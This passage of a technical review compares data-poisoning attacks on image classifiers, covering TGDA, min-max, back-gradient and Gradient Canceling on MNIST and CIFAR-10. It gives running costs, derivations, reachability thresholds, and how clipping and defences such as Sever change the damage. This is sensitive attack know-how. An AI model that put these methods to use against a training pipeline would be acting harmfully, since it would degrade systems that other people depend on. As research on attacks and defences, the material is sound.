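| Min-max | 2.55 (0.7) | −0.03 (13) | −0.42 (63) | 90× |
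| Improved min-max | 2.79 (19) | 0.22 (73) | 0.06 (246) | 13× |
| Back-gradient | 2.53 (27) | 0.37 (239) | 0.09 (2,153) | 80× |
| TGDA | 2.79 (1.1) | 1.50 (15) | 1.11 (75) | 68× |
| *Accuracy on clean data* | *92.35%* | *98.04%* | *99.13%* | |

On logistic regression, the four optimised attacks do about equally well, and label flipping achieves more than half of their effect without any optimisation. On the neural networks, only TGDA does noticeable damage. The test set has 10,000 images, so a drop of 0.01 percentage points in accuracy is one image. After back-gradient ran for 2,153 hours, or about 90 days, the convolutional network misclassified nine more images. After improved min-max, it misclassified six more. Differences this small could easily be chance. The fully connected network misclassified 22 more images after improved min-max and 37 more after back-gradient. These may be real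 effects, but the paper reports the spread over repeated runs only for TGDA.

Even TGDA's drops on MNIST are smaller than the poison fraction. Lu and colleagues say that ideally the drop would be much larger than the poison fraction, as seems possible in simpler settings. When they increased ε, the damage grew only modestly.

### What the comparison leaves out

Lu and colleagues did not run Poison SVM, KKT or the model-targeted attack because they regarded all three as limited to convex models. The table therefore includes only the min-max family of attacks from the convex literature, and does not show whether cancelling gradients or choosing points by loss difference works on a network. The small experiment by Suya and colleagues remains the main evidence on the model-targeted attack.

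TGDA, the most successful attack on the networks, differentiates the condition that training has stopped. Poison SVM, which the paper classes as convex-only, does the same, so its omission matters less than it seems to.

The result for improved min-max is hard to interpret because Lu and colleagues don't say which target models they gave it. If the targets came from their label flips, which barely harmed the networks even at ε = 100%, the attack was aiming at nearly harmless models, and a drop of 0.22 or 0.06 points is about what one would expect. Lu and colleagues instead blame the failed assumption of convexity. Both explanations fit the results, and running the attack with a target known to be harmful would help to show which is right.

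### Where the hours go

The running time of an optimised attack is roughly the number of separate searches for poison the attacker makes, multiplied by the number of updates per search and the time per update. An update usually includes some retraining of the attacker's copy of the model and calculating a derivative, both of which take longer on a larger model.

Min-max, improved min-max and back-gradient all make poisoned points one at a time, so at ε = 3% they need 1,260 separate searches. On the convolutional network, each point takes an average of 3 minutes with min-max, 12 minutes with improved min-max and 1.7 hours with back-gradient (total hours divided by 1,260). Any of these times would be manageable for an attacker who wanted only a few points.

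Back-gradient took 39 times as long as min-max on logistic regression, 18 times as long on the fully connected network and 34 times as long on the convolutional one. Much of the difference probably comes from the derivative each attack computes. Min-max needs only the gradient of one point's loss, whereas back-gradient has to work backwards through training steps. The ratios are only a rough guide, since the two attacks used different code and ran on a cluster with two types of graphics processor.

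For TGDA, it is possible to work out the cost of the derivative from another experiment in the paper. By default, the attack alternates one attacker step with 20 training steps for the defender's model. Lu and colleagues also tried 20 attacker steps for each defender step and report that this took ten times as much computation. If an attacker step costs $a$ and a defender step costs $d$, then

$$20a + d = 10\,(a + 20d), \qquad\text{so}\qquad a \approx 20d.$$

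One attacker step therefore takes about as long as 20 ordinary training steps, and the default setting spends about equal time on the attacker's and defender's steps. The slower setting increased the accuracy drop on the fully connected network only from 1.50 to 1.71 points. Leaving out the defender's steps would halve the time, but the drop then fell to 0.02 points because the attacker was working against a model that was never trained on the poison.

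All of the attacks slow down sharply as the model grows. TGDA took 68 times as long on the convolutional network as on logistic regression, only slightly better than back-gradient at 80 times and min-max at 90. Improved min-max's running time grew least, by a factor of 13, but it already took 19 hours on logistic regression. TGDA was faster than back-gradient by a factor of 25 on logistic regression, 16 on the fully connected network and 29 on the convolutional network. This factor doesn't rise steadily with model size, as it should if TGDA's advantage came from handling large models better.

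TGDA saves time by making points in batches. It trains one network that can turn any number of clean images into poisoned ones, so its running time does not depend on ε. The other attacks take longer with each added point. If their time per point stays constant, then in the 75 hours TGDA takes on the convolutional network, back-gradient could make about 44 points, improved min-max 380 and min-max 1,500. At 1,260 points, TGDA is much faster than back-gradient but a little slower than min-max.

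Min-max was faster than TGDA on every model, which contradicts the paper's summary that TGDA beat all three attacks in both effectiveness and efficiency on neural networks. Min-max was, however, useless on the networks. The paper also describes TGDA as at least an order of magnitude faster than earlier attacks, but on the networks this is true only of back-gradient. Improved min-max took about five times as long as TGDA on the fully connected network and three times as long on the convolutional one.

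Even with batches, TGDA is slow on larger models. To attack ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Lu and colleagues split the data into eight parts and ran the attack on eight GPUs in parallel, which took 162 hours. They did not try back-gradient on CIFAR-10 because of the computation required.

An attacker could try to save time by making poison against a small model and using it on a large one. TGDA needs only 1.1 hours to make poison against logistic regression. That poison lowered accuracy by 0.12 points on the fully connected network and 0.27 points on the convolutional network. These effects are small, but 0.27 points is more than any of the older attacks achieved when they targeted the convolutional network directly, including the one that took 90 days.

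In the reverse experiment, poison made against the convolutional network lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 3.22 points, more than the 2.79 points from poison made against logistic regression itself. So TGDA had evidently not found the best attack even on the convex model.

### What 100 or 1,000 training images concealed

Some of these attacks looked far stronger in earlier experiments, but those experiments used very small training sets (100 images for Poison SVM and 1,000 for back-gradient).

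Poison SVM weakened as the training set grew, even though ε was fixed at 3% and the number of poisoned points therefore grew along with the number of clean ones. Lu and colleagues found the same for back-gradient on MNIST-1-7.

The paper does not explain the decline, but the derivative behind Poison SVM suggests a reason. To first order, adding $\varepsilon n$ points whose average gradient is $\bar g$ moves the parameters by

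$$\Delta w \approx -\varepsilon\,H^{-1}\bar g,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the average loss on the clean data. The size of the training set appears only through $H$. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a linear model has 784 weights, and 100 images can supply curvature in at most 100 directions. (In an SVM, only images near the margin supply any, so the true number is lower.) In the remaining directions, only regularisation holds the weights in place, and a few poisoned points can move them a long way. These directions still matter for test images, which differ from the 100 the model has seen. With thousands of images, the clean data resist the poison in many more directions. If this is right, the effect should level off once the training set is large enough to cover the directions that matter.

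The search for poison may also become less effective as the training set grows. At a 3% poisoning rate, an attacker has to place three points for a training set of 100 images, but 390 for the full MNIST-1-7 set of 13,007. Methods that choose these points one at a time cannot optimize them jointly.

Experiments on small training sets also understate how long the attack takes on large ones. If the attacker makes points one at a time and goes through the whole training set for each, poisoning the same fraction of a set ten times larger takes ten times as many points and ten times as much work per point. On this estimate, going from 1,000 images to 42,000 multiplies the running time by 42², or about 1,800. An attack that takes a minute on the smaller set would take more than a day on the larger one.

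However, training-set size cannot explain the main result. On the full-size training set, back-gradient still lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 2.53 points, compared with 0.37 and 0.09 points for the networks, so the type of model also matters.

### Weaknesses of the benchmark

Lu and colleagues say little about the baselines, which is the biggest weakness apart from the missing spreads. They state that both versions of min-max can be modified to attack neural networks, and that they ran the existing code because it could not fit into their batch architecture. They do not describe the changes. The instructions for their public code, *TGDA Attack*, cover only TGDA, not the modified attacks. Anyone checking the min-max rows would have to guess how to search for the worst-fitted point in a network and how long to search.

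The baseline attacks may not have been at full strength. Koh and colleagues reported that improved min-max raised the error of a ten-class linear SVM on MNIST by 6.2 percentage points at ε = 3%, while in this comparison it raised the error of logistic regression by only 2.79 points. The models differ, and Koh and colleagues gave the attacker the test set, but a gap that large between two linear models is surprising.

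The label flips were also weaker than they could have been, because the $10-y$ rule leaves a 5 as a 5. If the flipped images are a typical sample, about one flip in eleven leaves the label correct. The rule turns a 0 into 10, which is not a digit, and the paper does not report what label those images received. As noted earlier, the min-max accuracies on the two networks are identical to those in a different experiment in the paper, so there is some doubt about where they came from.

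Results on MNIST may understate the danger. Lu and colleagues found CIFAR-10 easier to poison. At ε = 3%, TGDA lowered accuracy by 4.29 points on a small convolutional network and 5.54 on ResNet-18. When a network gets 99% of MNIST digits right, the boundaries between classes can presumably move a lot without causing many more errors, since most digits are far from any boundary.

### Reruns and newer measurements

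Lu (2025) reprints the comparison with the same numbers in a doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild*. Lu recalls that researchers in 2022 generally thought indiscriminate poisoning was harmless to deep networks, and argues that this may have been premature. Lu asks whether the attacks had so little effect because the problem is inherently hard or because the optimisation algorithms were not good enough.

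*Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (Liao, Dangel and Yu, 2026) suggests that the algorithms were responsible. It repeated TGDA at ε = 3%, both in its original form and with KFAC in place of the slow inverse-Hessian calculation. KFAC is an approximation that treats each layer separately and is quick to invert. The paper also tested BOME, which avoids second derivatives, for comparison. The table gives average drops over five runs, with hours in brackets.

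| Attack | Logistic regression, MNIST | Fully connected network, MNIST | Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flip | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| BOME | 2.22 (0.4) | 1.63 (3.0) | 2.15 (5.9) |
| TGDA | 2.78 (0.7) | 1.48 (7.3) | 2.04 (21.5) |
| TGDA with KFAC | 5.40 (0.4) | 3.99 (3.2) | 3.44 (6.2) |

The two TGDA results on MNIST are within 0.02 points of the originals, with a spread of 0.04, so the main positive finding seems solid. The replication is not independent, because Yaoliang Yu is an author of both papers. The CIFAR-10 result is less than half the original 4.29. The network's clean accuracy was also lower, at 64.30% instead of 69.44%, so the network or its training must have differed.

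With KFAC, the fully connected network lost 3.99 points, more than logistic regression lost to any attack in the original comparison. The solver had therefore limited the attack on both models. The network was still harder to damage than logistic regression, so weak optimisation explains only part of its resistance, but the gap is much smaller than in the min-max rows. Liao and colleagues did not rerun min-max or back-gradient, and did not test a convolutional network on MNIST.

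Other follow-ups also leave out the older attacks. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) uses the same three MNIST models but compares its new attack with TGDA and gradient matching, a method from targeted poisoning. So nobody appears to have checked the weakest rows of the original table.

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* provides some support for the label-flip result for logistic regression. It gave random wrong labels to part of an 8,000-image sample of MNIST. With 5% of the labels wrong, logistic regression lost 2.4 percentage points of accuracy. This is in line with the 1.52 points lost at ε = 3%, although the attack in this paper changed existing labels and added no images. A random forest, which combines many decision trees and is far more flexible than a linear model, lost less than one point even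 with 20% of the labels wrong. This suggests that flexibility also protects models other than neural networks against scattered label errors.

Other researchers have since reported much larger drops in neural networks' accuracy. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 14 points by replacing 2.5% of the training images. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* instead starts from a harmful gradient that an attacker would like to feed into training and constructs data that produce a similar one.

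Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *Let the Neurons Die*. Their experiment is the closest to the original comparison because it used a fully connected network and the full MNIST training set. The poison was designed to switch off the network's units permanently by pushing them into a range where they output zero and stop learning. They added only 200 images, all with the same label (ε = 0.33%). In most of their tests, accuracy after five passes through the data was about 86–88%, compared with 96% after training on clean data.

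A loss of eight to ten points from a third of a per cent of poison is far more than TGDA achieved with nine times as much. But Li and colleagues ran each test once and stopped after five passes, while Lu and colleagues trained for 100. Some of the poisoned networks recovered to nearly normal accuracy within the five passes. One of these received 2,000 poisoned images spread over all ten labels, about the same share as in the original comparison. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the test set, so the lasting drops could mean that the attack made the network get one digit wrong every time and barely affected the other nine.

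## Gradient Canceling and the amount of poison a target model needs

The KKT attack looks for poison that makes the training gradient zero at a chosen harmful model. Its zero-gradient test, convex search, grid of class shares and label-flipped targets all cause problems on a neural network. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) addresses these problems with a version of the attack called Gradient Canceling. At ε = 3%, Gradient Canceling lowered the accuracy of a convolutional network on MNIST by 9.55 percentage points, far more than any of the five attacks the same researchers had earlier compared on MNIST.

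### What the attack keeps from KKT

As before, let $g$ be the average gradient of the clean data at the target $w_{\text{tar}}$, and $n$ the number of clean points. Gradient Canceling minimises $J = \frac12\|r\|^2$, where $r$ is $g$ plus $1/n$ times the sum of the poisoned points' gradients at the target. This is the KKT objective apart from the factor of one half, but the attacker solves it differently and a solution has a different meaning.

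Koh and colleagues relied on strict convexity to guarantee that training ends wherever the gradient is zero. Lu, Kamath and Yu give up this guarantee. They call a target "poisoning reachable" at a given ε if some set of poisoned points makes the total gradient zero there, even if the target is then a maximum or a saddle. The attacker has to retrain the model to find out whether the defender would end up at the target. The definition is loose enough to count the target $w = 0$ in the previous section's one-weight model as reachable. Lu, Kamath and Yu mention that one could add a curvature condition, but their attack doesn't use one.

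Gradient Canceling also does without KKT's convex search. It runs gradient descent on the poisoned inputs, which works for any smooth loss. The gradient for one poisoned input is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_j} = \frac1n\left(\frac{\partial^2 \ell(x_j,y_j;w_{\text{tar}})}{\partial w\,\partial x_j}\right)^{\!\top} r .$$

Gradient Canceling uses the same mixed second derivative as the influence attack, but its search, like that of the KKT attack, needs neither an inverse Hessian nor retraining. Standard software can compute the product involving this derivative with about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. The search can still get stuck because $J$ is not convex in the inputs.

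Gradient Canceling moves all $\varepsilon n$ poisoned points separately, whereas KKT used one distinct point per class. It starts from a random sample of clean images and keeps their correct labels. The sample fixes the class shares, so the attacker doesn't have to search a grid of them. Poisoning a network generally takes several distinct points, because each image contributes a rank-one matrix to the gradient of the last layer, and cancelling a clean gradient of rank $s$ therefore takes at least $s$ different images. With ten classes, $s$ can be as high as nine.

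Part of the problem remains convex for every model. If the attacker mixes two sets of poison, the mixture's average gradient is the weighted average of the two sets' average gradients, however complicated the network. Choosing how much of each candidate image to use is therefore a convex problem, and only finding the candidates is hard. The paper's appendix describes an algorithm that uses this by adding one new image per round. But each round requires a search over all possible images, much like the search that probably failed in Suya and colleagues' experiment on a small network.

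### Targets made by damaging the model directly

The other change is that an attacker who only needs a set of harmful parameters can create the target by altering the weights of a trained network, instead of training on flipped labels.

In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied how much damage small changes to a network's trained weights can do. Their method computes the gradient of the loss at those weights and takes one uphill step of a preset size. In one version, every weight moves by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss. Moving each weight of ResNet-34, a deep image network, by 0.001 cut its accuracy from 72.5% to 22.2% on ImageNet and from 94.3% to 36.1% on CIFAR-10. Random changes of the same size made almost no difference.

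Lu, Kamath and Yu call this method GradPC, for gradient-based parameter corruption, and measure its step relative to the size of the clean weights. With a relative step of 0.5, it lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST by 24.78 points. TGDA moved the same network's weights further, by 0.74, but lowered its accuracy by only 1.11 points. Poisoned data can evidently move a network's weights a long way without lowering its accuracy much, so the direction of the move matters more than the distance.

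The gradient did not always give the most harmful direction. With a relative step of 0.1, random changes lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 27.13 points and GradPC by only 0.44. The other two MNIST models showed the same pattern, the opposite of what Sun and colleagues found. The two methods may have measured the size of a step differently. In any case, GradPC may not produce the best targets available.

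### How hard a poisoned point can pull

Since GradPC alters the weights without using any training data, its targets may be impossible to reach with a realistic amount of poison. For logistic regression there is an exact test. Multiply each input by its label, +1 or −1, so that a prediction is correct when $w\cdot x$ is positive. The loss on one example is then $\log(1+e^{-w\cdot x})$, and its gradient is

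$$-\frac{x}{1+e^{w\cdot x}}.$$

Now take the stationarity condition at the target $w$ and multiply it by $w$. Writing $t_j = w\cdot x_j$ for the target's score on poisoned point $j$, this gives

$$w\cdot g \;=\; \varepsilon\times\text{average of }\frac{t_j}{1+e^{t_j}} .$$

The left side is the rate at which the clean loss rises as the target's weights are scaled up. If it is positive, the clean data pull the weights towards zero, and the poison has to pull them outwards just as hard. A poisoned point can do this only if the target classifies it correctly ($t$ positive), but the further the point lies on the correct side, the better the target already fits it and the smaller its gradient becomes. The pull $t/(1+e^t)$ is greatest at $t \approx 1.28$, where it is about 0.278. No poison can therefore make $w$ stationary unless

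$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \tau = \max\left(\frac{w\cdot g}{0.278},\,0\right).$$

If inputs are unrestricted and $w\cdot g$ is positive, this much poison is also enough. The attacker puts every poisoned point in the direction of $g$, at the distance where $t = 1.28$, and adjusts the distance slightly if ε is above τ. If $w\cdot g$ is negative, the poison has to pull inwards. A point that the target model badly misclassifies can pull with unlimited force, so any positive ε is enough. The same argument applies to an SVM with the hinge loss, where the greatest outward pull is 1 instead of 0.278.

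Least squares has no such threshold when the data are unbounded, because the gradient of $\frac12(w\cdot x-y)^2$ is $(w\cdot x-y)\,x$, which the attacker can make as large as they like in either direction. Suppose the clean data all have $x = 1$ and $y = 1$, and the target is $w = -1$. The clean gradient is −2. Poison with $x = 1$ and $y = -201$ has a gradient of 200, so ε = 1% cancels the clean gradient exactly. A smaller ε only requires a more extreme label. If the attacker had to keep $x = 1$ and could not use labels below −3, the largest available gradient would be 2, and ε would have to be at least 1.

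*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* tests the logistic threshold τ on a two-dimensional dataset that a clean model classifies perfectly. For target models that get everything wrong, Gradient Canceling reduced accuracy to 0% only when ε was at least τ. In higher dimensions, the attack tended to need an ε above τ, which the paper attributes mainly to harder optimisation.

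### The same errors at different prices

The threshold depends on the target's confidence as well as its error rate. Suppose a model has one weight and all the clean data lie at $x = 1$ after each input is multiplied by its label. Every negative $w$ then misclassifies every clean example. The clean gradient is $-1/(1+e^{w})$, so the target $w = -1$ has $w\cdot g = 0.731$ and needs an ε of about 2.63. The target $w = -0.1$ makes the same errors but has $w\cdot g = 0.0525$ and needs an ε of about 0.19.

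The saving comes from placing the poison further away. To get $t = 1.28$ with $w = -0.1$, the attacker must put the poisoned points at about −12.8, well outside the range of the clean data. If inputs must stay between −1 and 1, the best position is −1, where each poisoned point has a gradient of $1/(1+e^{0.1}) = 0.475$. Cancelling the clean gradient of −0.525 then requires ε ≈ 1.11.

| Target $w$ | ε needed, any input allowed | Position of the poison | ε needed, inputs between −1 and 1 |
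|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.63 | −1.28 | 2.72 |
| −0.1 | 0.19 | −12.8 | 1.11 |
| −0.001 | 0.0018 | −1,280 | 1.001 |

If the poison inputs are unrestricted, an attacker can make the model wrong about everything with an arbitrarily small amount of poison. So τ limits which parameters the attacker can reach, but not how much they can reduce accuracy. Once the inputs are restricted, the attacker needs more poison than clean data, whichever wrong model they target.

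Lu, Kamath and Yu point out that shrinking a target's weights reduces the amount of poison needed to reach it. In one example, the target is the clean model with its weights doubled. It makes the same predictions as the clean model, yet reaching it takes ε = 0.67. With ε = 0.52, the attack failed at every learning rate they tried, but it succeeded immediately when they divided the target's weights by 1.1, which lowers τ to about 0.51.

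They also halved the targets for the three MNIST models. At ε = 3%, the accuracy drop rose from 22.97 to 44.11 points for logistic regression, from 6.10 to 9.29 for the fully connected network, and from 9.55 to 12.03 for the convolutional one. The main reported results therefore understate the accuracy drop the attack can cause.

### More classes and more layers

With more than two classes, a poisoned point can affect the scores of several wrong classes at once. The constant 0.278 rises to about 1.10 for ten classes and 3.15 for the 200 classes of TinyImageNet, a dataset of 100,000 small training images. This lowers the proven limit by a factor of about 4 for ten classes and 11 for TinyImageNet. The paper still reports τ with the two-class constant because it predicted the results better. For the multi-class models below, the reported τ is therefore a rule of thumb, well above the proven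 limit.

The proven limit also applies to neural networks. The last layer of a network is a linear classifier whose inputs are the features that the earlier layers compute. The gradient with respect to this layer's weights is zero at any stationary point, so the same inequality holds with the last layer's weights and gradient in place of $w$ and $g$. The argument does not require convexity. In this respect the limit is stronger than Suya and colleagues' lower limit on the number of points, which assumes that training finds the global minimum. Neither limit applies if training stops before the gradient reaches zero.

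But a target that passes this test may still be unreachable, because the same poison also has to cancel the gradient of every earlier layer, and there may be no image that produces the features the last layer requires. Canceling the full gradient gives one equation per parameter, and ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters. At ε = 3%, the attacker has at most 1,500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, with a total of 4.6 million pixel values, so in general an exact solution doesn't exist. Even if one did, training on the poisoned data might end at different parameters.

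### What happened at 3%

The table shows accuracy drops in percentage points after retraining from scratch. The second column shows the drop from using GradPC's weights directly, without any poisoning.

| Model and data | Target's own drop | Reported τ | Gradient Canceling, ε = 3% | ε = 10% | ε = 100% | TGDA, ε = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 70.87 | 1.15 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 | 2.79 |
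| Fully connected network, MNIST | 20.03 | 2.48 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 | 1.50 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 24.78 | 0.98 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 1.11 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 21.69 | 1.29 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 5.54 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 24.77 | 1.08 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 4.42 |

When ε equalled the reported τ, the attack nearly matched its target. For example, the fully connected network lost 19.05 points, compared with 20.03 for the target.

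At ε = 3%, none of the attacks can have reached its target, because the proven minimum ε, even with the constants for many classes, ranges from about 0.10 for ResNet-34 to 0.63 for the fully connected network. The damage at 3% came from poison that was designed to produce a bad model but did not fully produce it, as Koh and colleagues had also seen with SVMs. The paper's procedure for choosing targets discards any whose τ is above the available ε. Applied strictly, it would have ruled out every target in the table at 3%, and with them the attack's best-known results.

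Lu, Kamath and Yu also ran Gradient Canceling with targets that TGDA had produced at ε = 100%, which helps to separate the effect of the target from that of the search. At ε = 3%, accuracy dropped by 2.66 points for logistic regression, 1.39 for the fully connected network and 0.98 for the convolutional one, slightly less than TGDA itself achieved with the same amount of poison. These targets were mild, with a drop of only 4.76 points for the convolutional network, so no attack aimed at them should be expected to do much more damage than that. Even so, most of Gradient Canceling's improvement over TGDA seems to come from aiming at a more harmful model.

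### Pixel limits and defences

In the main MNIST results, poisoned pixels can take values that no clean image contains. When Lu, Kamath and Yu clipped the poison to the range of the clean training data, the accuracy drop at ε = 3% fell from 9.55 to 5.87 points for the convolutional network, from 6.10 to 3.25 for the fully connected network, and from 22.79 (22.97 in the main results) to 11.28 for logistic regression. The one-weight example shows the same effect, but much more strongly. The clipping results cover only MNIST, so it is unclear how much of the damage on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet depends on out-of-range values.

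Sever, a defence that removes the training points whose gradients stand out most, reduces the damage further. It lowered the convolutional network's drop from 9.55 to 5.55 points with unclipped poison, and from 5.87 to 4.36 with clipped poison. Clipping makes the poison weaker but harder to detect. Lu reports that Sever cut TGDA's drop on the same network from 1.11 to 0.98 points, so Gradient Canceling still does clearly more damage there. On the fully connected network, it does only slightly more after Sever, where clipped poison causes a drop of 2.26 points and TGDA causes 1.32.

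Filtering by influence estimates helped much less, and the convolutional network still lost 8.57 points of accuracy to unclipped poison. Lu, Kamath and Yu also tested Deep Partition Aggregation, which trains many models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote. At ε = 0.8%, Gradient Canceling lowered the undefended convolutional network's accuracy by 2.77 points. With 1,200 parts, the defence reduced this drop to 1.66 points, but splitting the data lowered accuracy from 99.13% to 95.53% before any attack, a larger loss than the poison caused without the defence.

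### Seeds, architectures and a later test

Every retraining run in the paper used the same random seed. This makes the comparison between attacks fair but leaves open whether the poison works on a network that starts from different weights. Koh and colleagues had warned about this problem, and Suya and colleagues had run into it. A GradPC target lies fairly close to one particular clean network, and the defender's training may be much more likely to end up nearby if it starts from the same weights as that network did. The appendix adds no results for other seeds or for poison made against one architecture and used on another. The attacker also knows the clean training data.

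*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) provides some further evidence, though not an independent replication, because Lu and Kamath are among its authors. It uses Gradient Canceling to test "unlearning" methods, which try to remove the effect of particular training examples without retraining from scratch. The target, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, had an accuracy of 81.67% with 750 poisoned images, 77.20% with 1,000 and 69.62% with 1,250, which is 2.5% of the training set. A network trained on the remaining data for only ten passes reached 89.24%, so the poison lowered accuracy by at least about 8, 12 and 20 points.

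These figures are averages over eight runs, so the attack's success is less likely to depend on a lucky seed, although the paper doesn't specify whether the runs had different initial weights. The attacker again knew the architecture and the training algorithm. The attacker could also change each image by any amount, because powerful poison is hard to make with so few images when changes are limited. Pawelczyk and colleagues accept that attacks like this may be unrealistic, but consider them suitable for testing unlearning.

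Making the poison took about a week, roughly as long as TGDA took for the same network on eight GPUs. This is surprisingly long, since a thousand passes over 1,250 images process as many images as 25 passes over CIFAR-10, which should be manageable even with the extra derivative. Much of the week may have gone into finding a target or adjusting the settings.

The damage was also easy to reverse. In the most heavily poisoned case, ordinary training on only the clean data raised accuracy from 69.62% to 83.48% after two passes and to 86.69% after ten. This makes sense if the poison was holding the network at parameters where the clean gradient is far from zero, because without the poison nothing cancels that gradient and training moves the network away from them. But the defender has to know which images to remove. Continuing to train only the last few layers lowered accuracy to 63.80% after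 ten passes, which suggests that much of the harm was in the earlier layers.

### Resistant networks or weak attacks?

The older attacks were weak against convex models as well as networks. On logistic regression, the four optimised attacks in the earlier comparison did about equally well, but Gradient Canceling did about eight times as much damage with the same amount of poison, or four times as much with clipped poison. The similar results of the older attacks therefore did not reflect a natural limit. Because those attacks fell so far short on a convex model, their results on networks are weak evidence of how well a network can resist poisoning.

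On MNIST, the networks still lost less accuracy than logistic regression, but their targets were also much milder. Lu, Kamath and Yu used a relative GradPC step of 1 for logistic regression, which produced a target with an accuracy drop of 70.87 points. For the two MNIST networks they used a step of 0.5, which produced targets with drops of 20 to 25 points. Dividing the accuracy drop at 3% poison by the target's drop gives 32% for logistic regression, 30% for the fully connected network, 39% for the convolutional network, 63% for ResNet-18 and 53% for ResNet-34. By this measure, the two MNIST networks were about as easy to push towards a harmful target as logistic regression, and the larger ResNets were easier.

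The measure isn't ideal, because a milder target may be easier to approach. GradPC can produce a far worse convolutional network, with a drop of 86.15 points at a relative step of 1, but a larger step also raises τ. A direct test would use targets with equal drops and equal thresholds for logistic regression and the networks, clip the poison to valid pixel values, and retrain from several new seeds. Without such a test, the small drops in the earlier comparison are better evidence that the targets were poorly chosen and the optimisation was weak than that non-convexity protects the networks.

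## Differentiating through training: back-gradient, TGDA and metagradient attacks

Gradient Canceling makes the attacker's problem easier by aiming for one particular bad model instead of the highest possible test loss. Other attacks on neural networks keep the original goal, a high validation loss after retraining, and change how the attacker computes its gradient. Poison SVM and the influence attack differentiate the condition that a model meets when training has finished, which ties the result to one finished model. An attacker can instead differentiate the training run itself, which is a sequence of ordinary calculations. If the attacker fixes the starting weights, the order of the data and the number of steps, the chain rule applies to that sequence whether or not it ends at a minimum.

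### Two steps of training, forwards and backwards

Take the earlier task of fitting one number $w$ to a list by squared error. The clean numbers are 1, 1 and 1, and the poisoned number is $x = 5$, so the mean is 2. If the loss on each number is half the squared error, the gradient of the average loss is $w$ minus the mean. Two steps of gradient descent from $w_0 = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.5 give

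$$w_1 = 0 - 0.5\,(0-2) = 1, \qquad w_2 = 1 - 0.5\,(1-2) = 1.5 .$$

Let the validation data be a single 1. The validation loss is then $\frac12(1.5-1)^2 = 0.125$, and its slope in $w_2$ is 0.5.

To find how this loss depends on $x$, the attacker works backwards through the steps, which is called unrolling. Raising $x$ by a small δ raises the mean by δ/4, which directly raises the result of each step by 0.125δ. Half of any change in $w_1$ also carries over into $w_2$. The slope of the loss at $w_2$ is 0.5, so the second step contributes $0.5 \times 0.125 = 0.0625$ to the gradient and the first contributes $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.125 = 0.03125$, for a total of about 0.094. Training to the end would give $w = 2$ and a gradient of 0.25, so unrolling two steps gives the right sign but less than half the size.

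This calculation needs no inverse Hessian, so it also works for the two-weight network that predicts $abx$, whose Hessian has no inverse at its minima. Starting from $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, with $x = y = 1$ and the same learning rate, two steps bring the product $ab$ to 0.99. The derivatives of the trained weights $a$ and $b$ with respect to the label $y$ are then 0.38 and 0.66. These values depend on the starting weights, as they should, because a different start leads to a different network.

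### What a short run leaves out

For any model trained by gradient descent with learning rate η, let $H_t$ be the Hessian of the average training loss at step $t$, and $B_t$ the mixed second derivative of the poisoned point's loss. Differentiating one training step gives

$$\frac{dw_{t+1}}{dx_p} = (I-\eta H_t)\,\frac{dw_t}{dx_p} \;-\; \frac{\eta}{n}\,B_t .$$

Each step adds the poisoned point's latest pull and multiplies all earlier effects by $I-\eta H_t$. If the curvature stays constant, then in a direction with curvature $h$ the effect of $T$ steps is proportional to

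$$\frac{1-(1-\eta h)^T}{h}.$$

When $\eta h$ is between 0 and 2, this approaches $1/h$ as $T$ grows. This limit is the inverse Hessian used in Poison SVM and the influence attack, so for a well-behaved convex problem, unrolling gives the same result as the implicit derivative in the limit.

The unrolled and implicit derivatives disagree when the curvature $h$ is small. With $\eta h = 0.001$, 60 steps capture only about 6% of the full response. Poison can move the model furthest in these low-curvature directions, so an attacker who unrolls a short run may overlook much of the damage the poison could do. In a completely flat direction, the unrolled derivative has the finite value $\eta T$, while the implicit derivative is undefined. In a direction with negative curvature, the unrolled derivative grows exponentially with the number of steps.

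### Back-gradient: running gradient descent in reverse

Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, used unrolling to poison a neural network through all its layers. They argue that the implicit derivative requires training to meet the stationarity condition with high numerical accuracy, which takes too much computation for a deep network. Their attack instead differentiates through a truncated training run of $T$ steps, and its running time is proportional to $T$.

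The backward pass needs the parameters at every step, and storing them all takes a lot of memory. Back-gradient instead recomputes them in reverse order. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient at each step, so the attacker adds it back. But the step from $w_1$ to $w_2$ used the gradient at $w_1$, which the attacker no longer has. The published pseudocode uses the gradient at $w_2$ instead. In the example above, that gives $1.5 + 0.5\,(1.5-2) = 1.25$, although the true $w_1$ was 1.

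The error does no harm in this example because the second derivatives are the same everywhere. In a network they change with the weights, so the attacker would differentiate a slightly different training run from the one that took place. Small learning rates keep the error small. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe gradient descent with a fixed step size as exactly reversible, while *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* lists it among the methods that are not. The example supports the second view, at least for the rule as printed.

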